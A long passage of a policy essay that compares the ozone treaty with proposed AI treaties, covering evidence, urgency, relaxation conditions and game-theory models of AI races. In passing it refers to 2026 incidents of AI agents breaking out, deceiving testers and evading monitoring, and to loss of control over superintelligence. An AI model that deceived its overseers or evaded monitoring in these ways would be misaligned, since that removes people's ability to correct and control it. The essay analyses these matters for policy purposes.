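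Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, when governments already have a tested remedy in corporate liability. If they are right, the incidents are more a matter for courts and regulators than for a treaty.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Their earlier essay on AI as a normal technology argued that AI's effects will spread through society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. Many people in AI safety, by contrast, see the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

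Unlike these incidents, the ozone hole was the harm itself. It was already larger than anyone had predicted, and Solomon says that without action a hole would have covered the whole planet by about 2050. A break-in with minor effects is at most an early sign of the harm that a treaty on superintelligence would aim to prevent. The hole also surprised everyone, so they all had to revise their views. The Hugging Face incident can fit what people already believed, since Bengio can say that researchers had predicted something like it and a skeptic can say that badly secured software always escapes.

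That limits how much such an incident should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 5 percent and thinks the incident was twice as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't. The odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the estimate to about 9.5 percent. A researcher who thinks the incident was equally likely in both worlds has no reason to change their estimate.

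Some worried researchers spoke out more strongly afterwards. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), company leaders and researchers ask governments and rivals to impose the restraint that no company dares to adopt alone. The incidents may therefore have had some of the ozone hole's political effect, at least inside the industry, without settling the scientific question the way the aircraft measurements did.

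### Forecasts about systems that nobody has built

Skeptics can argue that the ozone comparison fails here. Scientists could measure the rates of the reactions that caused ozone loss in a laboratory, put the results into a model and check the model against air samples. A forecast of catastrophe from superintelligence concerns a system that nobody has built, and there is no known equation for predicting its behavior from that of today's agents.

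Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that the Montreal Protocol was also based on projections. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, although scientists had not yet established a worldwide decline in ozone and official estimates of the eventual loss had varied widely over the previous decade. They would not have reached a treaty that year if they had waited for agreement on the size of the harm.

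The reply is correct that governments don't need certainty before they act. But the ozone forecasters shared a model and disagreed about the numbers. Every official estimate showed a loss, and a better measurement of a reaction rate would change all the estimates in the same direction. AI researchers disagree about which model to use. Some extrapolate from agents that deceive their testers and others from earlier technologies that people learned to manage, so both groups can take the same incident as confirmation.

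Researchers could narrow that disagreement by committing to predictions before running tests. Each side could state, for example, how often it expects agents of a given ability to evade monitoring after a year of improved safeguards, and what result would change its mind. Such tests would cover only the behavior of existing systems, not that of the more capable ones people fear. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late.

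More agreement among scientists might also fail to persuade the governments that matter most. The European producers of the 1980s based their resistance on the science, so new findings could weaken it. But in the remarks Hendrix quotes, President Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". A better estimate of the risk would weaken that argument only if it convinced him that the winner would be in danger too.

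## Time to act and the chance to undo damage

Governments can afford to wait for better evidence if a harm grows slowly and heals once they act. The urgency of a problem therefore depends on more than its speed. It depends on:

- how long governments take to agree on a treaty after the first warning
- how long the treaty takes to reduce the harm
- whether the damage heals
- whether anyone sees partial damage early enough to change course

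### How much time the ozone layer allowed

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 hypothesis, but only 28 months after the British report of the ozone hole.

The atmosphere has responded even more slowly than the diplomats did, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A gas's lifetime is the time it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting amount once emissions stop. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 57.5 years and CFC-12 of about 100, so about half the CFC-11 and two-thirds of the CFC-12 released in 1987 are still in the air.

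Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica kept increasing until about 2000. According to NOAA, the largest ozone hole on record occurred in September 2000, 13 years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the chemicals have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole.

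The WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. Their 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their current policies. The full 2026 edition, due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise those dates. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

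The ozone layer can recover because sunlight constantly makes new ozone. Ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone. Chlorine speeds up the destruction of ozone but doesn't stop this process, so ozone returns as the chlorine disappears, though its return doesn't cure people who got skin cancer in the meantime.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone hardly changed until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years.

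A shorter delay would also have been costly. CFC concentrations were rising by about 4 percent a year in the 1980s, so five more years of growth would have raised them by 22 percent. If emissions then stopped, the extra time a gas would need to fall to any given level would be

extra years = lifetime × ln(1.22).

A five-year delay would have made CFC-11 reach its target about 16 years later and CFC-12 about 25 years later. Those totals include the delay itself, plus about 11 more years for CFC-11 and 20 for CFC-12. They are only a rough guide, because countries cut production in stages and old equipment kept leaking.

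### Mistakes that the parties could survive

With the ozone layer, the parties also had time to discover their mistakes. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* simulates a pessimistic scenario for the secret CFC-11 production of the 2010s, in which most of the gas had gone into foam and the producers took another ten years to wind down production. Even in that scenario, ozone recovery would have been delayed by only about two years.

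The exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw materials was a larger mistake. The negotiators expected this use to decline, but it grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6 percent of the chemicals now escape, instead of the assumed 0.5 percent. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what the factories of 2000 would have released at the assumed rate (2.63 × 7.2). Reimann and colleagues estimate that emissions at current rates could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. The parties can still end the exemption.

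Some of this was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, noted in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

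### How far AI would move during the same delays

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. For scale, GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o3, from April 2025, are 22 points apart on Anthropic's internal version of the index.

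Model generations are a cruder measure, because companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and had reached GPT-6 by September 2026, an average of about 25 months per generation. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 took at most 13 months.

| Delay in the ozone case | Points on the Epoch index | Generations at 25 months each | Generations at 13 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
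| 28 months, from the report of the ozone hole to the treaty | 33 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 13 years, from the hypothesis to the treaty | 182 | 6.2 | 12 |

The bottom row shows that a treaty as slow as the Montreal Protocol would govern a different technology from the one that prompted it. At the end of 2013, 13 years before the end of 2026, researchers had not yet invented the transformer. The row is not a forecast, because a two-year trend is weak evidence about the next 13 years.

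Even 28 months is long compared with the gaps between competitors. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, they would match today's best American models 21 months before the signing. A country that already had the chips could start building a data center once the talks began, finish it in 4 to 12 months, and complete a 100-day training run more than a year before the signing.

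A treaty on AI could work faster than the Montreal Protocol did. CFCs kept building up over Antarctica for 13 years after governments agreed to cut them, but once governments could enforce a ban on large training runs, larger models would stop appearing. Existing models would remain, though, and people would keep finding better ways to use them.

Downloaded open-weight models are more permanent than CFCs. The ozone treaty's parties can destroy CFCs that haven't escaped, and in November 2026 they approved another technology for doing so, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ultraviolet light slowly breaks down the CFCs already in the air. The danger from a downloaded model may still shrink as people adapt, for example when software companies fix the flaws a hacking model can exploit. Defenses against a new pathogen would probably take much longer.

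### Which AI harms leave time for correction

Many AI harms leave governments time to respond. If chatbots give bad medical advice or companies stop hiring young people, the harm builds up over months or years. Researchers can measure it, governments can change the rules, and people can see whether the change helped. Some victims will never recover what they lost, but society can still limit further harm.

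An engineered pandemic would be much more sudden than ozone depletion, and the deaths could not be undone. Governments could probably still tighten the rules afterwards, as they often do after disasters. Losing control of a superintelligence could take away that ability too, because people would no longer be able to shut the system down or replace it, whatever they had learned from the failure.

Gradual harm isn't always reversible either. A government might hand decisions about its power grid, its budget and its army to AI one at a time, and it could reverse each step soon after taking it. But after ten years, it might no longer have anyone who could do the work without the AI.

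Slow damage in one place also does not guarantee slow change everywhere. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics barely changed for decades, then collapsed. Measurements elsewhere would have given plenty of warning, because scientists knew that the same chemicals were destroying ozone over the poles. Researchers dispute whether the AI incidents of 2026 are a comparable warning of a loss of control.

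### Acting before the evidence is in

The possibility of permanent damage is a reason to act earlier on AI than governments did on ozone. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p if nobody acts, and w is the chance that a clear warning would arrive in time for governments to prevent it. If they wait for the warning, the remaining risk is

p × (1 − w).

If AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when nobody acts, waiting for a warning leaves a risk of 0.5 percent if a timely warning is 90 percent likely, but 4 percent if it is only 20 percent likely. Two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about waiting. For the ozone layer, a timely warning was likely because the damage was measurable long before most of the ozone had gone. Nobody knows how likely a timely warning is for a loss of control over AI, and even a clear one would be wasted if governments needed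 another 28 months to respond.

The pace of AI is also a reason for governments to hold back, because early rules are likely to be wrong. A treaty written in 2013 would probably have regulated the wrong systems, and even recent limits on training compute become less effective as training gets more efficient. A bad rule could delay a useful medicine or push developers toward a method that is harder to monitor. It could also use up the political will that a better treaty would need a few years later.

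Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different rules. The second is strongest against detailed technical standards that would be hard to change, and weaker against rules that keep later choices open. For example, a government that requires a company to keep a model's weights secret for another six months can drop the requirement if the model proves harmless, but the company can't take back weights it has published. Building the means to count chips and stop training runs also doesn't commit anyone to using them.

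A long halt to AI development is harder to undo than it looks. Companies might lose their staff and investors, and a country that cheated would keep its lead after the treaty ended. Officials whose jobs depend on the treaty might be slow to admit that the danger had passed. Governments may be unwilling to accept strict limits early unless they know how they would end.

### How an agreement could be relaxed

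The ozone negotiators mostly had to worry about tightening their treaty, because CFCs will never become harmless. A treaty that limits AI also needs a way to loosen its limits, because AI might become harmless if researchers learned to control it reliably. Existing treaties offer little help with this. Finke examined the exit terms of eight agreements, including the ozone treaties, START and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

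Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a test that must be met before the limit is raised. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that parties meet it only when the danger has fallen. It should also be easy to check, leave governments some control and have worked in earlier treaties. For a treaty among NATO members and China, Finke puts accuracy first and national control second.

| Condition for raising the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
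|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Easy to check, with many precedents | The danger may not have fallen, and developers can prepare to race ahead on that date |
| No serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to check | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limit, and a quiet period says little about larger models |
| Approval by an expert council | Can judge progress in safety directly | Governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter most |
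| A joint international AI project | Would reduce the race between developers | It requires exceptional cooperation, and any country whose membership is essential gains a veto |

Progress in safety is the most accurate of these tests in principle, but Finke gives an example of how hard it is to measure. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none found an attack that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its limit after the first result would have raised it too early.

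Finke therefore proposes that governments impose the limits at once and decide later how to relax them. The Vienna Convention put study before limits, but AI could change greatly while the parties were still studying it.

Under Finke's plan, the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new international body would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would have to agree on the conditions. If they couldn't do so within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, a shorter notice period than in most of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison.

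The weak point is that a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, so the limits would expire however dangerous AI still was. Making the limits continue until the parties agreed to lift them would solve that problem, but it would let a single country keep them in place forever, and fewer governments might join. Finke suggests a possible compromise in which the consent of a chosen group of parties would be enough to move to the next phase.

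Finke would also raise the compute limit gradually. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations and developers wanted to reach 10²⁷, the parties could allow three tenfold increases and test the new models after each one. They would then see some of the consequences before deciding on the next increase, much as the ozone treaty's parties did between rounds of cuts. The increases would have to be small enough that people could still shut down the first model to show a serious problem.

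## The cost of restraint and the gain from acting alone

The companies that made CFCs had fairly little to lose. Two data tables from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), put combined sales of the two main CFCs at 749,000 tonnes in 1986. If those sales made up the whole $10 billion market that Scher describes, the average price was about $13 a kilogram. That seems high for a chemical that companies made cheaply in bulk, so the market was probably smaller.

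The products that relied on CFCs were worth far more than the CFCs themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories made in 1987 used them. But appliance makers only needed a different chemical, and a spokesperson said the switch would be manageable if they could buy one in commercial quantities. CNN Money reported in 1988 that chemical makers would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new factories.

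By comparison, OpenAI alone took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So a limit on AI would cost its investors mainly the profits they expect later. CFCs were a mature product with modest profits, and nobody was losing billions on them in the hope of a much larger market.

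*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, about a sixth to a quarter of the world's present output. It also cites a 2023 projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment. The trillions are a forecast, but companies are already investing. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the government's upward revision of the 4.3% growth figure partly to business investment in the AI build-out, along with consumer spending.

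### Stopping, freezing or slowing

Few proposals for an AI treaty demand giving up AI altogether. A treaty could freeze capability at today's level, so that people kept using existing models but nobody built better ones, or it could delay the next advance by a year or two. Critics sometimes overstate the loss from such a treaty by counting everything AI might ever produce.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's AI is worth $200 billion a year to the American economy, and that each further year of progress adds another $200 billion a year. Over ten years the three kinds of restraint would cost:

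| Kind of restraint | Loss in the first year | Loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping all use of AI | $0.2 trillion | $11 trillion |
| Freezing capability at today's level | Nothing | $9 trillion |
| Delaying all further progress by one year | Nothing | $1.8 trillion |

A freeze costs nothing at first, but after ten years it has cost almost as much as a complete stop, because most of the value was still to come. The difference between the two would probably be larger in practice, since companies are still learning to use the models they have and would continue to during a freeze. A one-year delay costs much less than either.

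The ozone treaty banned certain chemicals, but people could still run refrigerators because there were substitutes. An AI freeze would let people keep using today's systems but deny them improvements. Scher and colleagues also considered a less demanding alternative to their long halt. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough.

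### What the American estimates for ozone rest on

Sunstein reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates of what the Montreal Protocol was worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars. He also reports the ozone loss that forecasters expected in each case.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
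| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits were 170 times the costs under the treaty, and would have been 65 times the costs if the United States had acted alone. New technology later brought the actual cost below the estimated $21 billion.

Most of the benefit was to health. The forecasters expected that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 and there would be more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would cut the deaths to 200,000 and the cataract cases to two million. Because so many of the deaths lay far in the future, the estimated benefit depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a benefit's value for each year of delay. At 2 percent, a dollar of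 benefit a century from now is worth 14 cents today, and at 5 percent, less than one cent.

The EPA used a low discount rate, but a higher one would not easily have reversed the conclusion. If every benefit had arrived after 100 years, raising the rate from 2 to 5 percent would have cut their present value by a factor of 18. The benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs at 5 percent, though not at 7 percent. DeCanio (2003) writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that officials recognized at the time that they were making ethical judgments about risk and future generations. Sunstein adds that those future generations were American.

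The time horizon also affects the estimates. Sunstein also gives worldwide figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that stop at 2060. They show benefits of $1,131 billion against costs of $235 billion, or less than five to one, with about 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided. The whole world can't plausibly have gained less than the United States, so the two estimates can't be combined. The only conclusion both support is that the treaty was worth having.

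The estimate for acting alone contains an oddity. By 2100, American action on its own would have made almost no difference, with 49 percent of the ozone gone instead of 50, because production in other countries would have kept growing. Yet the estimate gives the United States 38 percent of the treaty's full benefit for acting alone. The forecasts for 2050 seem to explain this. American action would have prevented 5.3 percentage points of ozone loss by then, and the treaty 13.8 points, and

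3,575 × 5.3 / 13.8 = 1,373.

The match is exact, so whoever produced the estimate probably scaled the treaty's benefit by the ozone saved in 2050. Scaling it by the ozone saved in 2100 would give 3,575 × 1 / 48.8, or about $73 billion. That smaller benefit makes the case for acting alone much weaker, but it is still more than three times the cost.

These numbers had some influence. The White House budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA favored them, and a participant quoted by Sunstein recalls that a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers was "a major break". In a Council memo from May 1987, *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore used the EPA's risk assessment to argue that a freeze and a further cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths. Moore called the resulting estimate of economic benefits a lower bound, but it assumed that people would not change their behavior, and some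 would presumably have stayed out of the sun more as the ozone layer thinned.

### Two objections to the method

Magraw criticizes Sunstein's figures for climate change rather than the ozone table, as do Orszag and Dinan, but both criticisms matter more for AI than they did for ozone. Magraw argues that cost-benefit analysis is too speculative to guide policy when nobody can say how likely the worst outcomes are, and that it leaves out ethics and human rights. Cost-benefit analysis also goes wrong when a treaty is one step in a series. Developing countries refused binding climate targets until rich countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions, so part of the value of an early cut was its effect on what others did later. An American limit on AI might have similar value if it made a Chinese limit more likely, and a calculation that treated China's behavior as fixed would miss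 it.

Orszag and Dinan object to how economists handle catastrophes. The climate estimates multiplied an enormous possible loss by experts' guess at its probability, then treated the result as a certain loss. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 trillion becomes a certain loss of $10 trillion, as though a government would be indifferent between the two. Their comparison with insurance would justify paying more than $10 trillion to avoid the risk, just as people pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. They also point out that a catastrophe in one region would spill over into others, which makes it hard to work out each country's share of the damage.

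Neither objection changes the conclusion about ozone. The estimated benefits were 65 times the costs, so the estimate could be badly wrong and action would still be justified. It also left out the risk of a sudden collapse of the ozone layer, which American officials had begun to warn about in 1985. No calculation about AI shows benefits exceeding costs by such a wide margin.

### Why ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States

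In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint costs each side more than its own restraint is worth to it. The American numbers don't fit. Suppose the other countries' cuts were worth the difference between the two benefits, 3,575 − 1,373 = 2,202. The net benefit to the United States, in billions of dollars, would then be:

| | Other countries cut | Other countries do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts | 3,554 | 1,352 |
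| United States does not cut | 2,202 | 0 |

Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals made the United States $1,352 billion better off whatever other countries did, so it had no reason to cheat. It would have been in a prisoner's dilemma only if the cuts had cost it between $1,373 billion and $3,575 billion.

The costs and benefits of cutting CFCs were different for other countries. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to ICI. Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. For developing countries, the cuts cost more than they were worth without outside money. The ozone problem could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for some governments even though the most important one had reason to act whatever the others did.

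The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the treaty measured its cuts from 1986, so the country still had to make the 50 percent reduction. Sunstein therefore overstates the case when he says that it had essentially met the treaty's requirements before the treaty existed. The worldwide sales figures show that the early action on sprays achieved little by itself.

| Use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Sales in 1976 (thousand tonnes) | Sales in 1986 (thousand tonnes) |
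|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | 432 | 224 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 224 |
| Foams | 112 | 253 |
| Other uses | 52 | 47 |
| Total | 751 | 749 |

Sales of CFCs for sprays fell by almost half, but growth in foams and cooling offset nearly all of the drop. That helps explain why the United States, which gained from acting alone, still wanted a treaty. Full cooperation would bring it 2.6 times the benefits of acting alone, and American companies wanted an international market for their substitutes. DuPont also warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the agreement.

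### The same calculation for AI

A state that restrains its AI industry while its rival races gives up some growth, as it would with any costly regulation. It also risks being overtaken, which had no real counterpart in the ozone case, because a country that kept making CFCs did not gain power over one that stopped. So restraint alone pays only if

fall in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe > forgone growth + loss from being overtaken.

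The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Take two equal rivals, and measure everything in trillions of dollars for one of them:

- A catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion, about 33 years of American output.
- Restraint costs $10 trillion in forgone growth, slightly more than the ten-year freeze above.
- A state that races while its rival holds back gains an extra $30 trillion from being ahead, and the rival loses $30 trillion.
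- If both states hold back, there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, the risk is 85 percent of what it would be if both did, since one racer is enough to build a dangerous system.

The remaining variable is the risk of catastrophe if both states race. If that risk is 3 percent, a state that races alone gains 10 + 30 = 40 and has an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 25.5, for a net gain of 14.5. The same calculation gives the other results.

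| Outcome for one state | If a full race carries a 3% risk | If a full race carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | +14.5 | −45 |
| Both race | −20 | −90 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −55.5 | −115 |

At 3 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, each ends up at −20 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. At 10 percent it is an assurance game. A state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, because racing would lower its payoff by 45. A state that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing gives it −90 and holding back gives it −115.

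The four kinds of government differ only in the risk. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with a loss of $3,400 trillion, the cost of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans if each life is valued at $10 million.

| What the government prefers | Risk of a full race, with a loss of $1,000 trillion | Risk of a full race, with a loss of $3,400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, even if its rival offers to stop | Below 1% | Below 0.3% |
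| Mutual restraint, but it would cheat (prisoner's dilemma) | 1% to 4.7% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Restraint if its rival holds back (assurance game) | 4.7% to 27% | 1.4% to 7.8% |
| Restraint even if its rival races | Above 27% | Above 7.8% |

A government that accepted either the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5 percent or its mean of 16.2 percent would be in the assurance game if a catastrophe cost $1,000 trillion. If a catastrophe cost $3,400 trillion, a government that accepted the mean would hold back even if others did not. Respondents were not asked about a race between states, so the comparison is loose. The boundaries also move if being ahead is worth more. A government that valued it at $100 trillion, perhaps because it expected a military advantage, would enter the assurance game only if the risk were at least about 13 percent.

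Two governments may disagree about the size of the risk, and one skeptic is enough to start a race. If Washington puts the risk at 3 percent and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have preferred mutual restraint, but it expects Washington to race, so it races too.

The 85 percent figure also matters a lot because it determines how much of the danger a state can remove by stopping alone, which here is only 15 percent. In the ozone case, the share was 38 percent on the 2050 forecasts and 2 percent on the 2100 forecasts, but the American cuts were so cheap that even 2 percent was enough to justify them. Restraint on AI costs much more, so a state would have to remove much more of the danger by itself to justify it.

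### What published models of AI races find

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes two prominent defenders of the pessimistic view. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because the incentive to break out of it and reach superintelligence first is too great. The commentator Hunter Ash thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because a state can build a bomb without using it but can't build a superintelligence without unleashing it. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

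The post replies with a short calculation. If winning the race is worth W, losing control of the AI costs D, and the chance of losing control is q, then racing against a rival that has stopped is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Stopping is worth zero. A state therefore prefers to stop when

q > W / (W + D).

Ash's 50 percent threshold is right if doom is only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that the value of winning (W) might be as large as the harm of doom (D) to a leader who thinks superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That is a fair point about leaders, whose interests differ from their countries'. The post's author doubts that government officials think about life extension when making these decisions, though heads of AI companies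 might.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result by another route. In their game, the first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops AGI carefully while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game when the left side is smaller. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a careful rival is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, so countries that put the shared cost at 10 will race, while countries that put it at 30 can cooperate. Because one accelerating country causes the whole cost, careful development never pays in this game when the rival accelerates. That assumption is more pessimistic than the 85 percent above.

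Other work uses payoffs that leave little room for cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down alone becomes less secure. This formula captures the fear of falling behind but omits the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both countries. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Over the whole game, two safe players earn 59 each on average, while two unsafe players earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent, although being unsafe remains tempting in every round.

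*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when a state should stop racing. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas imply that a state should pause if its rival also pauses and a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. To justify pausing alone, the catastrophe would have to be at least about 8.9 times as bad.

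This changes when one rival is ahead. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. The leader should then pause alone once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower should pause only once a catastrophe would be 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, and even then only if the leader does too. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. A state gives up less by pausing in this model than in most treaty proposals, because it is only taking maximum care and can still win the race later.

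Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. That evidence shows growing concern, but a government gives up far less by founding an institute to test models than by accepting a moratorium. Their paper also treats each country as a single rational player, although they acknowledge that leaders who face elections every few years may put short-term interests first.

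Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is more optimistic about how much one country could achieve. Gan simulates a leader with a six-month head start, using assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months to do safety research, and 27 percent if both pause. Pausing alone therefore reduces the risk almost as much as a joint pause. The leader can pause for a year without being overtaken because the follower had been learning from the leader's discoveries, and with fewer of them to copy, it needs the full year to catch up.

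That result assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its transition to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Gan also reports results under the alternative assumption that each country has to get through its own transition safely. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent under the first assumption but leaves it at 79 percent under the second, because the follower still has to make its own dangerous transition. Whether acting alone helps therefore depends on whether a safe superintelligence in one country could prevent a disaster in another, which nobody knows.

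Gan then asks how long a joint pause could last when each side might cheat. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, mutual racing 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. An inspection system can deter cheating even if it fails to catch most violations in time. If it has a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time, and detection leads to a race worth 1.0, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5, no more than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so the system offers little reassurance if one success could be catastrophic.

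Monitoring also becomes more expensive during the pause, because countries keep adding computing power. A cheat could catch up in 12 months at the start but in less than six after two years, so inspectors have to work faster. In Gan's example, the two countries stop finding the agreement worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a cost that looks small beside the value of AI could still end a treaty.

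When Abraham and colleagues let countries in the RAND model choose again in every round, cooperation can survive if, until AGI arrives, countries gain more from careful development than from accelerating. In the example above, where the advantage from accelerating exceeds the shared danger by 6, they have to gain only 0.67 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Countries that think AGI is close have less reason to care about future rounds, so they are harder to hold to an agreement.

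Other models explain why developers might race toward something they expect to harm them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and risk. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) treats the race between the United States and China as a game of preemption. Investors normally wait when a project is very uncertain, but fear that the other side will move first can remove the value of waiting.

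Several of these models imply that states can cooperate if they believe the danger is large enough compared with the prize, but the models can't be used to estimate how large the danger is. Most of them produce a prisoner's dilemma if the reader assumes a low risk of catastrophe and an assurance game if the reader assumes a high one.

### Paying or sharing

The United States gained so much from the Montreal Protocol that it could easily afford to help pay other countries to join. Full participation was worth $2,202 billion more to it than acting alone. The treaty's fund, which was enough to bring in China and India, started with at most $240 million for three years from all the rich countries combined.

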